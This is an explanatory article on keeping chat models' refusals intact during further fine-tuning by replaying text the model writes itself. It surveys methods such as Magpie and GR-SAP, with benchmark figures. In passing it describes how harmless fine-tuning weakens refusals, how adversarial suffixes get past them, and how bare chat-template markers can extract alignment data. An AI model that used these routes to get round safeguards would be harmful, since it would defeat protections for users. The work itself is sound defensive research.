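# Replaying a model's own outputs to preserve alignment when the original alignment data is unavailable

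## What is replay, and why would a fine-tuner need a substitute for the original alignment data?

Replay, or rehearsal, is a way to keep a neural network from losing old skills while it learns new ones, by training it on material that represents its earlier learning alongside the new data. Here the skill to preserve is alignment, a chat model's trained tendency to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Companies and individuals often train released chat models further on their own data, which tends to weaken the refusals. Replay could preserve them, but the developer usually hasn't published the examples that taught the model to refuse. A possible substitute is text generated by the model itself.

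### Alignment training, and how later training erodes it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. At that stage it can continue text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Developers therefore add a second stage of training before release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that people would rate highly. Direct preference optimization has the same goal but trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

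Alignment data are the prompts and answers that a developer uses at this stage. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety portion as unsafe prompts paired with the intended safe responses, which are often refusals. Other alignment examples teach the model to be helpful. The reference model is the released model, frozen before anyone trains it further. If someone downloads two copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and trains only one, the copy set aside is the reference model.

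Fine-tuning here means this further training, usually on a small, narrow dataset. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) calls a dataset "benign" if it contains no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. School maths problems fit this description. They don't encourage a model to help with a burglary, but they also give it no practice at refusing, and Alssum and colleagues suggest that the training can disturb parameters on which refusals depend.

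*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets degrades safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones does. In *GR-SAP* (2026), Fang, Zhou and Chen fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tested it at intervals on prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset that includes harmful requests in disguise. A guard model, which is a separate classifier, flagged unsafe replies, and the harmful score is the percentage of replies it flagged. Llama-3's score rose from 10.50 before the maths training to 21.48 by step 3,000 and 22.88 by step 7,000. Its refusals had become markedly less reliable, with most of the decline in the first 3,000 steps.

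WildJailbreak was the hardest of the four safety test sets for this model. Averaged over all four, Llama-3's harmful score rose from 3.73 to 9.24 after the maths training. The score of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 0.60 to 1.12, and Mistral-7B's rose from 37.25 to 50.61, though Mistral was already fairly unsafe before the training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that safety also declined in two other models after GSM8K training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so freezing the original weights is evidently not enough to prevent the decline. All of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and the effect could well be larger or smaller in bigger models.

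The scores also depend on which guard model grades the responses. Fang and colleagues used WildGuard. When they switched to Llama-Guard-3-8B, Mistral's starting average fell from 37.25 to 23.60, although the four models they tested kept the same order. Some of the labels are also debatable. Fang and colleagues cite Llama-3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as an example of unsafe behaviour, but plenty of novelists would regard that as ordinary help. A harmful score is therefore more trustworthy for comparing a model before and after training, using the same prompts and guard model, than as an absolute measure of danger.

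There is no settled account of why harmless data has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several candidates from earlier work:

- Alignment may govern only the first few tokens of an answer.
- It may depend on a sparse set of parameters.
- The far larger volume of pretraining data may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.
- Particular features of the fine-tuning data may override it.

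Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety more broadly, as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old task when they train on a new one. They consider safety the old task and the customer's data the new one. This connects the problem to a field that has worked on remedies for decades, though it doesn't settle which mechanism is responsible. Replay is one of the oldest of those remedies.

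### From stored examples to generated ones

The simplest form of replay keeps some of the old examples and mixes them into the new training data. Alssum and colleagues study such methods for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads the task data, and the company mixes in unsafe prompts and refusals that it has stored. This works because the company that aligned the model also runs the fine-tuning.

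In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, a way to rehearse earlier learning without stored examples. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) describes it as probing a network with random inputs and rehearsing the outputs. Random inputs are enough for a task as simple as pairing two binary patterns, but they failed on images of handwritten digits in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017). A classifier that rehearsed random noise, paired with the old network's responses, still forgot its earlier tasks. The paper's alternative, generative replay, trained a second network to produce images resembling the earlier training images. The old classifier labelled these images, and a new classifier trained on them together with the new data kept almost full accuracy on the earlier tasks. The old network can thus supply usable outputs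 if its inputs resemble those it learned from.

A language model needs no separate generator, because it already produces text. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest GPT-2 on three language tasks in succession and had it write its own examples of the earlier tasks before starting each new one. Its average score across the three tasks was 39.3 with plain fine-tuning and 79.7 with self-written examples equal to a fifth of the new task's data, close to the 81.5 it reached when trained on all three tasks at once. However, Sun and colleagues had specifically trained GPT-2 to write such examples on cue. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, did without that training. They point out that language models can sample text that approximates their own training distribution, and in their experiments such samples limited forgetting about as well as real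 pretraining data did. They measured general abilities such as mathematics and science knowledge. Refusing a dangerous request is a different sort of behaviour, and testing whether it is preserved requires separate experiments, such as those in *GR-SAP*.

### Why the original data is missing

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but Fang and colleagues write that developers rarely disclose the original alignment data. Marek and colleagues write that the pretraining data for most of these models is also undisclosed. A third-party fine-tuner is someone who fine-tunes a released model without access to its developer's alignment data, including the examples that taught the model to refuse.

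Of the four models in *GR-SAP*, only OLMo 2 had its training corpus released along with its weights. Fang and colleagues identified three collections in that corpus that deal explicitly with safety, namely CoCoNot, WildGuard (a dataset that shares its name with the guard model) and WildJailbreak. Researchers can therefore compare a substitute with the original data for OLMo 2, which they cannot do for Llama-3. However, WildGuard and WildJailbreak also supply two of the four safety test sets. The test questions come from separate portions, but OLMo 2 was trained on very similar material, which may partly explain why it scored only 1.45 on WildJailbreak before any maths training, against Llama-3's 10.50.

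A third-party fine-tuner could instead download a public safety dataset. Fang and colleagues think these datasets are often inadequate, because many lack rigorous verification and cover too few kinds of harm. A public dataset also contains answers that somebody else considered appropriate, which may not match the answers the model already gives and the fine-tuner wants to preserve.

### What a replay set consists of

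A replay example is a prompt with an answer. In one from Fang and colleagues, OLMo 2 first wrote a request, under the heading of human trafficking, for ways to travel between two places without detection. It then received that request as though a user had sent it, and declined. Here the reference model wrote both the prompt and the answer, but it doesn't have to. The prompt determines the situation the model trains on and the answer determines the response it learns, so one can be flawed even when the other is good. For example, a set of excellent refusals that never touches on fraud gives the model no direct practice at refusing fraud.

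The table crosses the possible sources.

| Source of the prompts | Answers from a stored dataset | Answers from the reference model | Answers from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored dataset | Replay of stored data; the developer's own alignment data belongs here | Self-generated replay (answers only) | Synthetic replay |
| The reference model | None: new prompts have no stored answers | Self-generated replay (prompts and answers) | Synthetic replay |
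| Another model | None: new prompts have no stored answers | Self-generated replay (answers only) | Synthetic replay |

Synthetic replay is the broader term for any set in which a model wrote the prompts or the answers, so everything in the self-generated column is also synthetic. In Shin and colleagues' method, a separate generator made the images and the old classifier labelled them, which corresponds to taking prompts from another model and answers from the reference model. *GR-SAP* takes both prompts and answers from the reference model, but replaces unsafe answers with refusals before training.

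The remaining choice is the loss, the number that training reduces. The standard choice in fine-tuning is next-token loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the token that comes next in the written answer. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is that probability. Suppose a replay answer begins "I can't", each word is one token, and the model in training gives "can't" a probability of 0.3 after "I". The loss at that position is about 1.20 (with natural logarithms). If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. Giving probability to "cannot" doesn't reduce the loss, even though "cannot" would begin an equally good refusal.

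Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses more information. It compares the whole spread of probabilities that the reference model assigns to the next token, $p$, with the spread from the model in training, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the reference model gives "can't" 0.6, "cannot" 0.3 and "can" 0.1, while the model in training has drifted to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The divergence is about 0.28. If the model in training returns to the reference model's probabilities, the divergence falls to zero. Next-token loss on the written word "can't" would still be about 0.51 at that point, and training on it would keep raising the probability of "can't".

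Over many answers sampled from the reference model, these pushes cancel out, and Marek and colleagues show that the two losses then move training in the same direction on average. Next-token loss gives a noisier signal because it uses a single sampled word at each position instead of the full spread of probabilities, but it needs only the text of the replay answers. KL divergence also needs the reference model's probabilities at every position, so the fine-tuner has to run the frozen copy during training or store its outputs beforehand.

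## Where do the rehearsal prompts come from?

The reference model will answer any prompt, but finding suitable prompts is harder. They should resemble the requests in the developer's alignment data closely enough to elicit the same behaviour, and a third-party fine-tuner has never seen those requests. Researchers have had models imitate a handful of examples, sampled from models with almost no input, asked models for requests on named harmful topics, and taken prompts from other sources. Most of these researchers wanted to preserve general ability and never measured refusals, with the exception of Fang and colleagues.

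### Imitating a few old examples

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, trained seven-billion-parameter models on a series of language tasks, such as question answering, summarisation and translation. Before each new task, they generate replay data for the one just finished. The original model, from before the series, is given two examples of the finished task and writes a new prompt and answer in the same pattern. They use this early version because training on narrow tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. The latest version then rewrites each answer, because it has learned the task. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into 20 groups, and the examples nearest the centre of each group go into the replay set. The clustering turned out to be optional,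 and picking examples at random sometimes worked better.

Huang and colleagues drew demonstrations from 20 of each task's 2,000 training examples and replayed 200 synthetic examples per task. They scored the models with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a correct answer's wording a model reproduces. After five tasks, Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 32.30 without replay, 50.52 with 200 real examples replayed per task, and 52.58 with the synthetic examples. Training on all five tasks at once gave 52.81. The synthetic examples did at least as well as the real ones, which is encouraging for cases where the original data is lost.

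Another experiment comes closer to the situation of a third-party fine-tuner. It used Alpaca-7b, which learned to follow instructions from a public set of 52,000 examples. Training the model on the five tasks without replay cut its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 21.08% to 8.82%. With Self-Synthesized Rehearsal, which drew its demonstrations from about fifty of the original examples, the win rate was 19.68%.

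Most fine-tuners don't have even fifty examples from the earlier training data, so Huang and colleagues tried demonstrations that were absent from that data but belonged to the same task. Llama-2-7b's average fell only from 52.61 to 52.54, and it stayed at 52.61 when the demonstrations were prompts without answers. The method can therefore work without the old data, but it still needs material that closely resembles it. Huang and colleagues ran no safety tests, but a fine-tuner who wanted to preserve refusals would have to write or collect some harmful requests and guess which kinds the developer had covered. New prompts probably stay close to the demonstrations, so a harm missing from the demonstrations could easily be missing from the replay set too.

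### Leaving the user's turn blank

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama-3-Instruct models only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the models wrote the sort of message a user might send. The method, also called Magpie, stops the text when the model marks the end of the message, then submits that message as an ordinary request to get an answer. By repeating this with random sampling, Xu and colleagues collected four million prompts and answers without giving the models any examples to imitate.

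Generating the prompts takes very little compute. For a set of three million examples from the eight-billion-parameter model, generating the prompts took 1.55 hours on four A100 GPUs, and generating the answers took 50 hours.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, offer a reason why a bare marker has this effect. Developers introduce the chat template only after pretraining, so the markers appear in training alongside alignment data. Text generated after a marker should then resemble that data, and OLMo 2 did produce some near-copies of its real training examples. The method requires control over the model's raw input. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has this control, but companies that sell access to closed models normally insert the markers themselves, so their customers can't end the input after the first one.

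The text a model writes after the marker isn't always a usable prompt. One of Barbero and colleagues' samples from OLMo 2 contains a multiple-choice maths problem, its five options, the answer and an explanation. Another, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is someone puzzling over a nested square root, which looks more like a model's reasoning than a user's question. This didn't matter to Barbero and colleagues, who wanted to recover training data of any kind, but a fine-tuner who needs clean prompts would have to trim or discard such samples.

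There is also a reason to expect chat models to be bad at writing users' messages. In supervised fine-tuning on conversations, developers usually mask the loss on the user's turns, so that only the assistant's words count:

$$L=-\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's. If a ten-token question precedes a forty-token answer, only the forty answer tokens contribute to the sum. The question is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it, so it could become very good at answering questions and still be poor at generating them.

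Marek and colleagues avoid having the model write the user's turn because they suspect that models trained with masking can reliably write only the assistant's side. Xu and colleagues, however, state that Magpie yields good prompts even from such models. They guess that the models retain some implicit memory of the prompts in their training data, but leave the explanation to later research.

Both could be right about different models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, used Magpie to make replay data with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, but found it "not fully compatible" with the Llama 2 chat models. For those they used a plain request for questions about everyday life instead. Xu and colleagues also report that models, especially the eight-billion-parameter one, sometimes stop playing the user when a conversation goes beyond one exchange. Replay sets built from single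 exchanges avoid this problem. Reading a few dozen samples before generating thousands would probably show whether a particular model can write the user's part.

### Starting from a blank page

Marek and colleagues go back a stage further and prompt the model in the format of pretraining, where a special token marks the start of each text. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only that token, it wrote text resembling its pretraining data, even though it had since gone through alignment training. Of the first three samples, one began with the title of a paper on a clinical trial, one with a passage on the origins of Cinderella, and one with Python code.

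They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and used three tests of science and general knowledge to measure how much it forgot. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy, but adding a KL penalty on the sampled texts prevented nearly all of the loss. Applying the same penalty to texts from the open pretraining data of OLMo 3, a different model, worked equally well.

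Prompting the model with only the start-of-text token requires the least from the fine-tuner, who needs no examples, list of topics or theory of what users ask. The model's own probabilities determine the subject. Marek and colleagues chose this approach partly because they saw no obvious way to collect prompts that would represent everything a model learned in pretraining.

Text such as a passage about Cinderella looks like a poor fit for preserving refusals, because it contains no user request and so gives the model no direct practice at declining one. The penalty might still protect refusals indirectly, by limiting how far training can change the model as a whole. Marek and colleagues did not test this, and their only experiment with a released chat model used one with about a billion parameters.

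### How often does ordinary sampling produce a harmful request?

Magpie at least produces conversations, but few of them are about anything dangerous. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sort the prompts from the 70-billion-parameter model by type. More than half were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. A guard model, Llama-Guard-2, flagged less than 1% of the examples in both of their datasets as possibly containing a harmful prompt or answer. Such a low rate is usually welcome in a general training set, but it means a random sample of 10,000 examples would contain fewer than 100 with anything for the model to refuse, and those would have to cover every kind of harm.

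Other specialised subjects are scarce too. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 2,000 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's self-generated dialogues, and only 100 concerned maths, logic or programming. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 221 such dialogues.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether this scarcity matters. They removed every dialogue on maths, logic or programming from the replay data and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of language tasks. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 75.8% to 65.6% without replay, but only to 74.2% with the full replay data and 73.7% with the filtered data. They conclude that much of the forgetting comes from the unfamiliar style of the new training text, and that replaying text in the model's own style counteracts it whatever the subject.

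A general sample may not protect refusals as it does arithmetic. If it did, the shortage of harmful prompts wouldn't matter. Solving a sum is a skill the model either keeps or loses, but refusing depends on telling some requests apart from others. A replay set in which the model always helps contains no examples of that distinction, and might even make the model more likely to comply. Sun and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their result leaves this open.

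A fine-tuner who wants harmful prompts could sample a great many and keep the few that a guard model flags. Magpie generates prompts quickly, and only the flagged ones would need answers, which limits the waste. If half a percent of three million prompts were harmful, 15,000 would be left. But all three million would have to be screened, and the harmful requests that a model generates on its own might cluster around a few familiar subjects.

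A system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, can also steer the sampling. Xu and colleagues placed one before the blank user turn. It described a chatbot for a particular field and the questions its users ask, and they obtained prompts about maths and prompts in Chinese. The same technique might produce safety prompts, but Fang and colleagues decided against it. Several prominent models, including OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B, have no system prompt, and in models that do have one, changing its wording can affect performance or safety unpredictably.

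### Asking for requests by topic

GR-SAP, Fang and colleagues' method, instead prompts the model directly for the kind of request it would refuse. Their list of 38 topics includes grave ones, such as terrorism, human trafficking and child abuse, and milder or more contestable ones, such as copyright, stereotypes and political controversy. A fixed template names one topic and leads the model to write a request that would raise concerns about it. The model writes the request within the assistant's turn, and a later step submits it as a user message. Because developers train models to write the assistant's turn, masking should be less of an obstacle than it is for Magpie.

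Fang and colleagues sampled 512 requests for each topic, which gave 19,456 candidates, but the topics overlap. White-collar crime, economic crime and financial crime are separate topics, as are theft and property crime, while cybercrime has only one. The raw set therefore leans towards offences involving money and property, only because the list divides them more finely.

Three filters then reduce the set. The first uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

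$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Fang and colleagues computed each request's perplexity with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They discarded the 5% of requests with the lowest perplexity, which tend to be trivial, and the 5% with the highest, which tend to be noise. This left about 17,500 candidates.

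The other two filters use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. If two requests had a similarity above 0.85, Fang and colleagues kept only one. They also removed a request as off-topic if its similarity to its own topic keyword was below 0.5.

The relevance filter is rather crude because it compares a whole sentence with a label of one or a few words. A request to split a payment into small amounts might well be about money laundering without resembling the phrase "financial crime". The filter could discard it, although models most need practice with disguised requests. The duplicate filter could treat two requests as equivalent when they share most of their wording but differ in purpose, which often determines whether a refusal is appropriate.

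The filters made little difference. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, mixing in replay data from each stage of filtering. Its average harmful score was 5.91 with no filters, 5.72 after the perplexity filter, 6.24 after duplicates were also removed, and 5.99 with all three filters. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. OLMo 2's score stayed between 0.54 and 0.57 throughout. Llama-3 improved greatly only when Fang and colleagues corrected its unsafe answers, which left the prompts unchanged. For models like these, a fine-tuner could probably skip the filters without much loss, though removing duplicates still leaves fewer prompts to answer.

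The procedure, including generating and correcting the answers, took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 graphics processor. It needs no examples or system prompt. The main assumption is that the list of topics is good enough. Fang and colleagues' list includes "weapons" and "endangering public health" but doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons by name, so they appear only if the model happens to write about them. A company deploying a medical or legal assistant would presumably want to add harms specific to its field. The list also has no category for harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model should answer.

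### Borrowing prompts from other models and public datasets

A model other than the reference model can write the prompts. Huang and colleagues tested this while the model in training still wrote the answers, which isolates the effect of the prompts. The average score was 52.71 with prompts from Llama-7b and 52.07 with prompts from Alpaca-7b, compared with 52.61 with the original prompts from Llama-2-7b. All three models worked from demonstrations of the old task, so the demonstrations may have mattered far more than the choice of model.

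Sun and colleagues obtained a less favourable result when another model supplied the replay data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept a GSM8K accuracy of 74.2% with its own dialogues but only 62.4% with dialogues from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen wrote both the prompts and the answers, so either could have caused the drop. Given Huang and colleagues' experiment, the answers are the more likely cause, although the two studies used different models and tests.

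Public datasets are the most convenient source because someone has already collected the prompts. The usual objection is that these prompts differ too much from those in the original alignment data. Ding and Wang (2025) raise it in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* and propose to reconstruct the original mix of instructions from the model. They sample from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which they call the "base model" although it has already had alignment training. Using essentially the same procedure as Magpie, they gave the model the opening of a user's turn and sampled 100,000 instructions. Llama-3, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then each wrote three answers to every instruction. All three models scored the nine candidates, and the answer with the highest average score went into the dataset.

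Ding and Wang combined this dataset with private medical questions and answers, which made up 17% of the mixture, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the result. The model averaged 39.21 on four general benchmarks, slightly above its 39.00 before training. When they replaced their dataset with each of eight public datasets in turn, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81.

GPT-4 and Qwen helped to write and select the answers in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence for sampled prompts than it first appears. In a simpler version, Llama-3 alone wrote one answer to each sampled instruction. The average was 38.81, which beat most of the public datasets but only tied with the best, Evol-Instruct. Ding and Wang report no result for training on the medical data alone, so it is hard to know how much forgetting there was to prevent. None of their benchmarks tests refusals.

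For safety, a fine-tuner could take harmful prompts from a public set such as Aegis or BeaverTails, discard the accompanying answers, and have the reference model write new ones. The fine-tuner would then not need to elicit harmful prompts from the model, which rarely produces them in ordinary sampling, and would also get requests the model might never have produced. Fang and colleagues compared GR-SAP with both datasets, but they kept the datasets' own answers after removing those labelled unsafe. With BeaverTails, three of the four models ended up considerably less safe than with no replay, while Mistral-7B's harmful score fell slightly. The experiment can't show whether the prompts contributed to either result. Rerunning it with the same prompts and new answers from the reference model would settle this and take fairly little compute.

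## Should the aligned model or another model write the answers?

Once a fine-tuner has prompts, a model has to answer them unless the answers come from a dataset. The reference model is the obvious choice because the fine-tuner wants to keep its behaviour, though a larger or more cautious model might write better answers. The usual argument for the reference model is that its answers are already probable under it, so training on them should change the weights less. Experiments on general abilities mostly support this argument. The evidence on refusals is weaker, and in some comparisons another model's answers improved safety more.

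### Why a model's own answers should disturb it less

Next-token loss raises the score of the token in the written answer and lowers the scores of all the others. If a token has probability $p$, its score gets an upward push of $1-p$ when that token appears in the answer and a downward push of $p$ when another token appears instead.

Suppose the reference model is about to refuse and gives "can't" a probability of 0.6. In 60% of the answers it samples, "can't" appears and gets a push of +0.4. In the other 40% another word appears, and "can't" gets a push of −0.6. The average is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$. The same holds for whole answers:

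$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $x$ the prompt and $y$ an answer sampled from the model. A model's own answers therefore have no effect on average at the start of fine-tuning. Once the new task has shifted the probabilities, they pull the model back towards its starting point.

Now suppose another model's refusals begin with "Sorry", to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.02. Each such example pushes "Sorry" up by 0.98, and there are too few pushes in the other direction to cancel this. The reference model could already refuse, so these examples teach it to refuse in different words, which changes weights that other behaviour may depend on.

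The cancellation is exact only when the answers are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. Sun and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likelier tokens, and excluded the least likely ones. Discarding bad answers also changes the distribution. The argument applies regardless of the quality of the answers, and if the reference model tends to comply with a harmful request, the compliant answer is the probable one.

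### Rewriting the new task's answers

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to the new task's data. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning, adds no replay examples. The reference model receives each task prompt with the dataset's answer and responds in its own words, using that answer as a guide. The model then trains on these responses. For maths problems, the method keeps the model's response only if its final result matches the dataset's, and otherwise uses the original answer.

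Most of the experiments used LoRA on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is now an old and weak model. Yang and colleagues tested safety with harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset, both as written and with adversarial suffixes, which are strings that attackers append to get past refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 99.81% of the plain instructions safely and 88.85% of those with suffixes.

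| Fine-tuning data | Safe rate, original answers | Safe rate, rewritten answers | With suffixes, original answers | With suffixes, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.12 | 87.12 | 54.81 | 65.58 |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 98.27 | 99.23 | 87.31 | 94.42 |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.73 | 97.88 | 83.65 | 88.65 |
| Alpaca (general) | 86.54 | 96.15 | 52.69 | 86.15 |
| Dolly (general) | 81.73 | 96.35 | 26.54 | 72.69 |
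| LIMA (general) | 81.35 | 94.42 | 58.08 | 78.08 |

Rewriting helped in every case, but the protection was partial, and weakest for maths. Training on GSM8K lowered the model's score on the plain instructions by 17.69 points, and rewriting recovered 5.00 of them. With suffixes, it recovered 10.77 of the 34.04 points lost. General helpfulness, however, recovered fully. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 66.04% to 23.38% with the original maths answers, but was 66.73% with the rewritten ones.

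The poor maths result may be partly because some original answers stayed in the training set when their rewritten versions failed the check. But the full recovery on AlpacaEval suggests that the model kept most of its usual manner. Refusals may depend on more than manner, and a fine-tuner who checked only the model's manner could miss a substantial loss of safety.

The safety measurement is also rather crude. Yang and colleagues classified replies by matching keywords, so a method could score well partly because it preserves the model's usual wording. They acknowledge that testing with AdvBench and a fixed set of suffixes doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

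They tested the claim about weights directly by varying the share of rewritten answers in the training set and measuring how far the weights had moved by the end. As the share rose, the weights moved less and the scores on maths, safety and helpfulness improved. This fits the argument well, but it doesn't show that the smaller movement caused the better scores. Rewriting also helped without LoRA. When they trained all the weights on GSM8K, the safe rate under suffixes was 37.31% with the original answers and 63.46% with the rewritten ones.

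### Self-dialogue compared with other data

Unlike rewriting, replay leaves the task data unchanged and adds other examples to them. In their version of replay, SA-SFT, Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 examples from five language tasks, including summarisation and translation, one to one with dialogues in which the reference model had written both sides. They did this for five chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training each once with LoRA and once by updating all its weights.

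For comparison, they replaced the dialogues with equal amounts of Alpaca or UltraChat, two public chat datasets. They also tried dialogues from five other models. The table gives the LoRA results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MMLU tests knowledge across academic subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the AGIEval questions come from China's university entrance exam.

| Data mixed with the new tasks | New tasks | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | AGIEval |
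|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 12.2 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 39.0 |
| None | 46.3 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 46.2 | 25.2 |
| Alpaca | 44.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 55.3 | 23.6 |
| UltraChat | 45.9 | 70.1 | 65.3 | 62.7 | 26.4 |
| Its own dialogues | 49.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 | 57.6 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct's dialogues | 46.9 | 72.8 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's dialogues | 49.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 55.9 | 26.4 |
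| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's dialogues | 44.6 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat's dialogues | 50.8 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 53.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat's dialogues | 49.5 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 54.3 | 25.6 |

The model's own dialogues did best on GSM8K and AGIEval and tied with UltraChat on MMLU, but UltraChat was clearly better on IFEval. Alpaca's scores on GSM8K and IFEval are identical, as they are under full fine-tuning (58.4), so one of those columns may contain a copying error.

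Qwen2.5-7B is better at GSM8K than Llama-3-8B, scoring 82.0 before any training, yet replaying its dialogues left Llama-3-8B worse at maths than no replay at all. The generator's quality alone therefore can't explain the results. Belonging to the same model family didn't help much either, since dialogues from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B made almost no difference on GSM8K. The closest substitute for Llama-3-8B itself was Llama-3-70B, a closely related and much stronger model. The prompts also varied with the generator, so the table can't isolate the effect of the answers. Sun and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, which makes gaps of a point or two hard to interpret.

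The SA-SFT paper states that the method "restores general-ability performance in all 50 evaluation scenarios" (five models, five tests and two ways of training). This is true only in the sense that SA-SFT matched or beat fine-tuning on the new tasks alone. In the main results, it matched or beat the original model in 20 of the 50 cases, and about half of the other 30 were within a point of it. Some losses were large. Llama-3-8B scored 39.0 on AGIEval before fine-tuning and 29.7 or 29.8 after SA-SFT, depending on which weights were trained. With all the weights trained, UltraChat did very slightly better, at 30.0. Training all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat with SA-SFT lowered its IFEval score from 44.6 to 25.1, although without replay it fell to 0.7. None of the five tests measures safety.

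### Is it really a matter of style?

Replay protected maths ability even when none of the replayed dialogues were about maths, so Sun and colleagues attribute much of the forgetting to style drift. They argue that unfamiliar formatting and phrasing cause large updates that have little to do with the content of the task but damage other abilities.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They mixed the new tasks with GSM8K's own training problems and tracked accuracy on the GSM8K test. Accuracy dropped sharply at first, then recovered slowly, and was still below its starting level when training ended at step 240. When they mixed in self-generated dialogues instead, accuracy barely changed. So, at least for a while, GSM8K problems in an unfamiliar style preserved accuracy less well than dialogues in a familiar style, even though most of the dialogues were about other subjects.

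Their mathematical version divides the average update from the task data, $g_{\text{task}}$, into a style part and a content part. They assume that self-generated text contributes almost nothing to the style part. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set is self-generated, the style part of the mixed update is then

$$P_S(g_{\text{mix}})\approx(1-\varepsilon)\,P_S(g_{\text{task}})$$

where $P_S$ picks out the style part. A one-to-one mixture has $\varepsilon=0.5$, which halves it.

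This derivation doesn't explain the experiments very well. Adding 10,000 dialogues to 10,000 task examples doubles the size of the training set, and Sun and colleagues trained on every set for three epochs (complete passes), so the mixed runs had twice as many steps. With half the style push at each step, the total is the same, at least for the plain gradient descent that the derivation assumes. The protection more likely comes from the pull described earlier, which appears only after the model has drifted, so an analysis of the starting point leaves it out. Sun and colleagues also don't measure the two parts separately, so style drift remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

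### Do the answers go stale?

The reference model is frozen, so its answers stay the same while the model in training moves away from it. Training data are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model in training. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) studied how much using on-policy data matters when a model learns a new task.

They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. The training answers came from one of three sources:

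- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, wrote them once.
- The initial model wrote them once.
- The model in training wrote new ones throughout, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO rewarded the correct ones.

Only correct answers were kept for the first two sources. Forgetting was measured as the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, including two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

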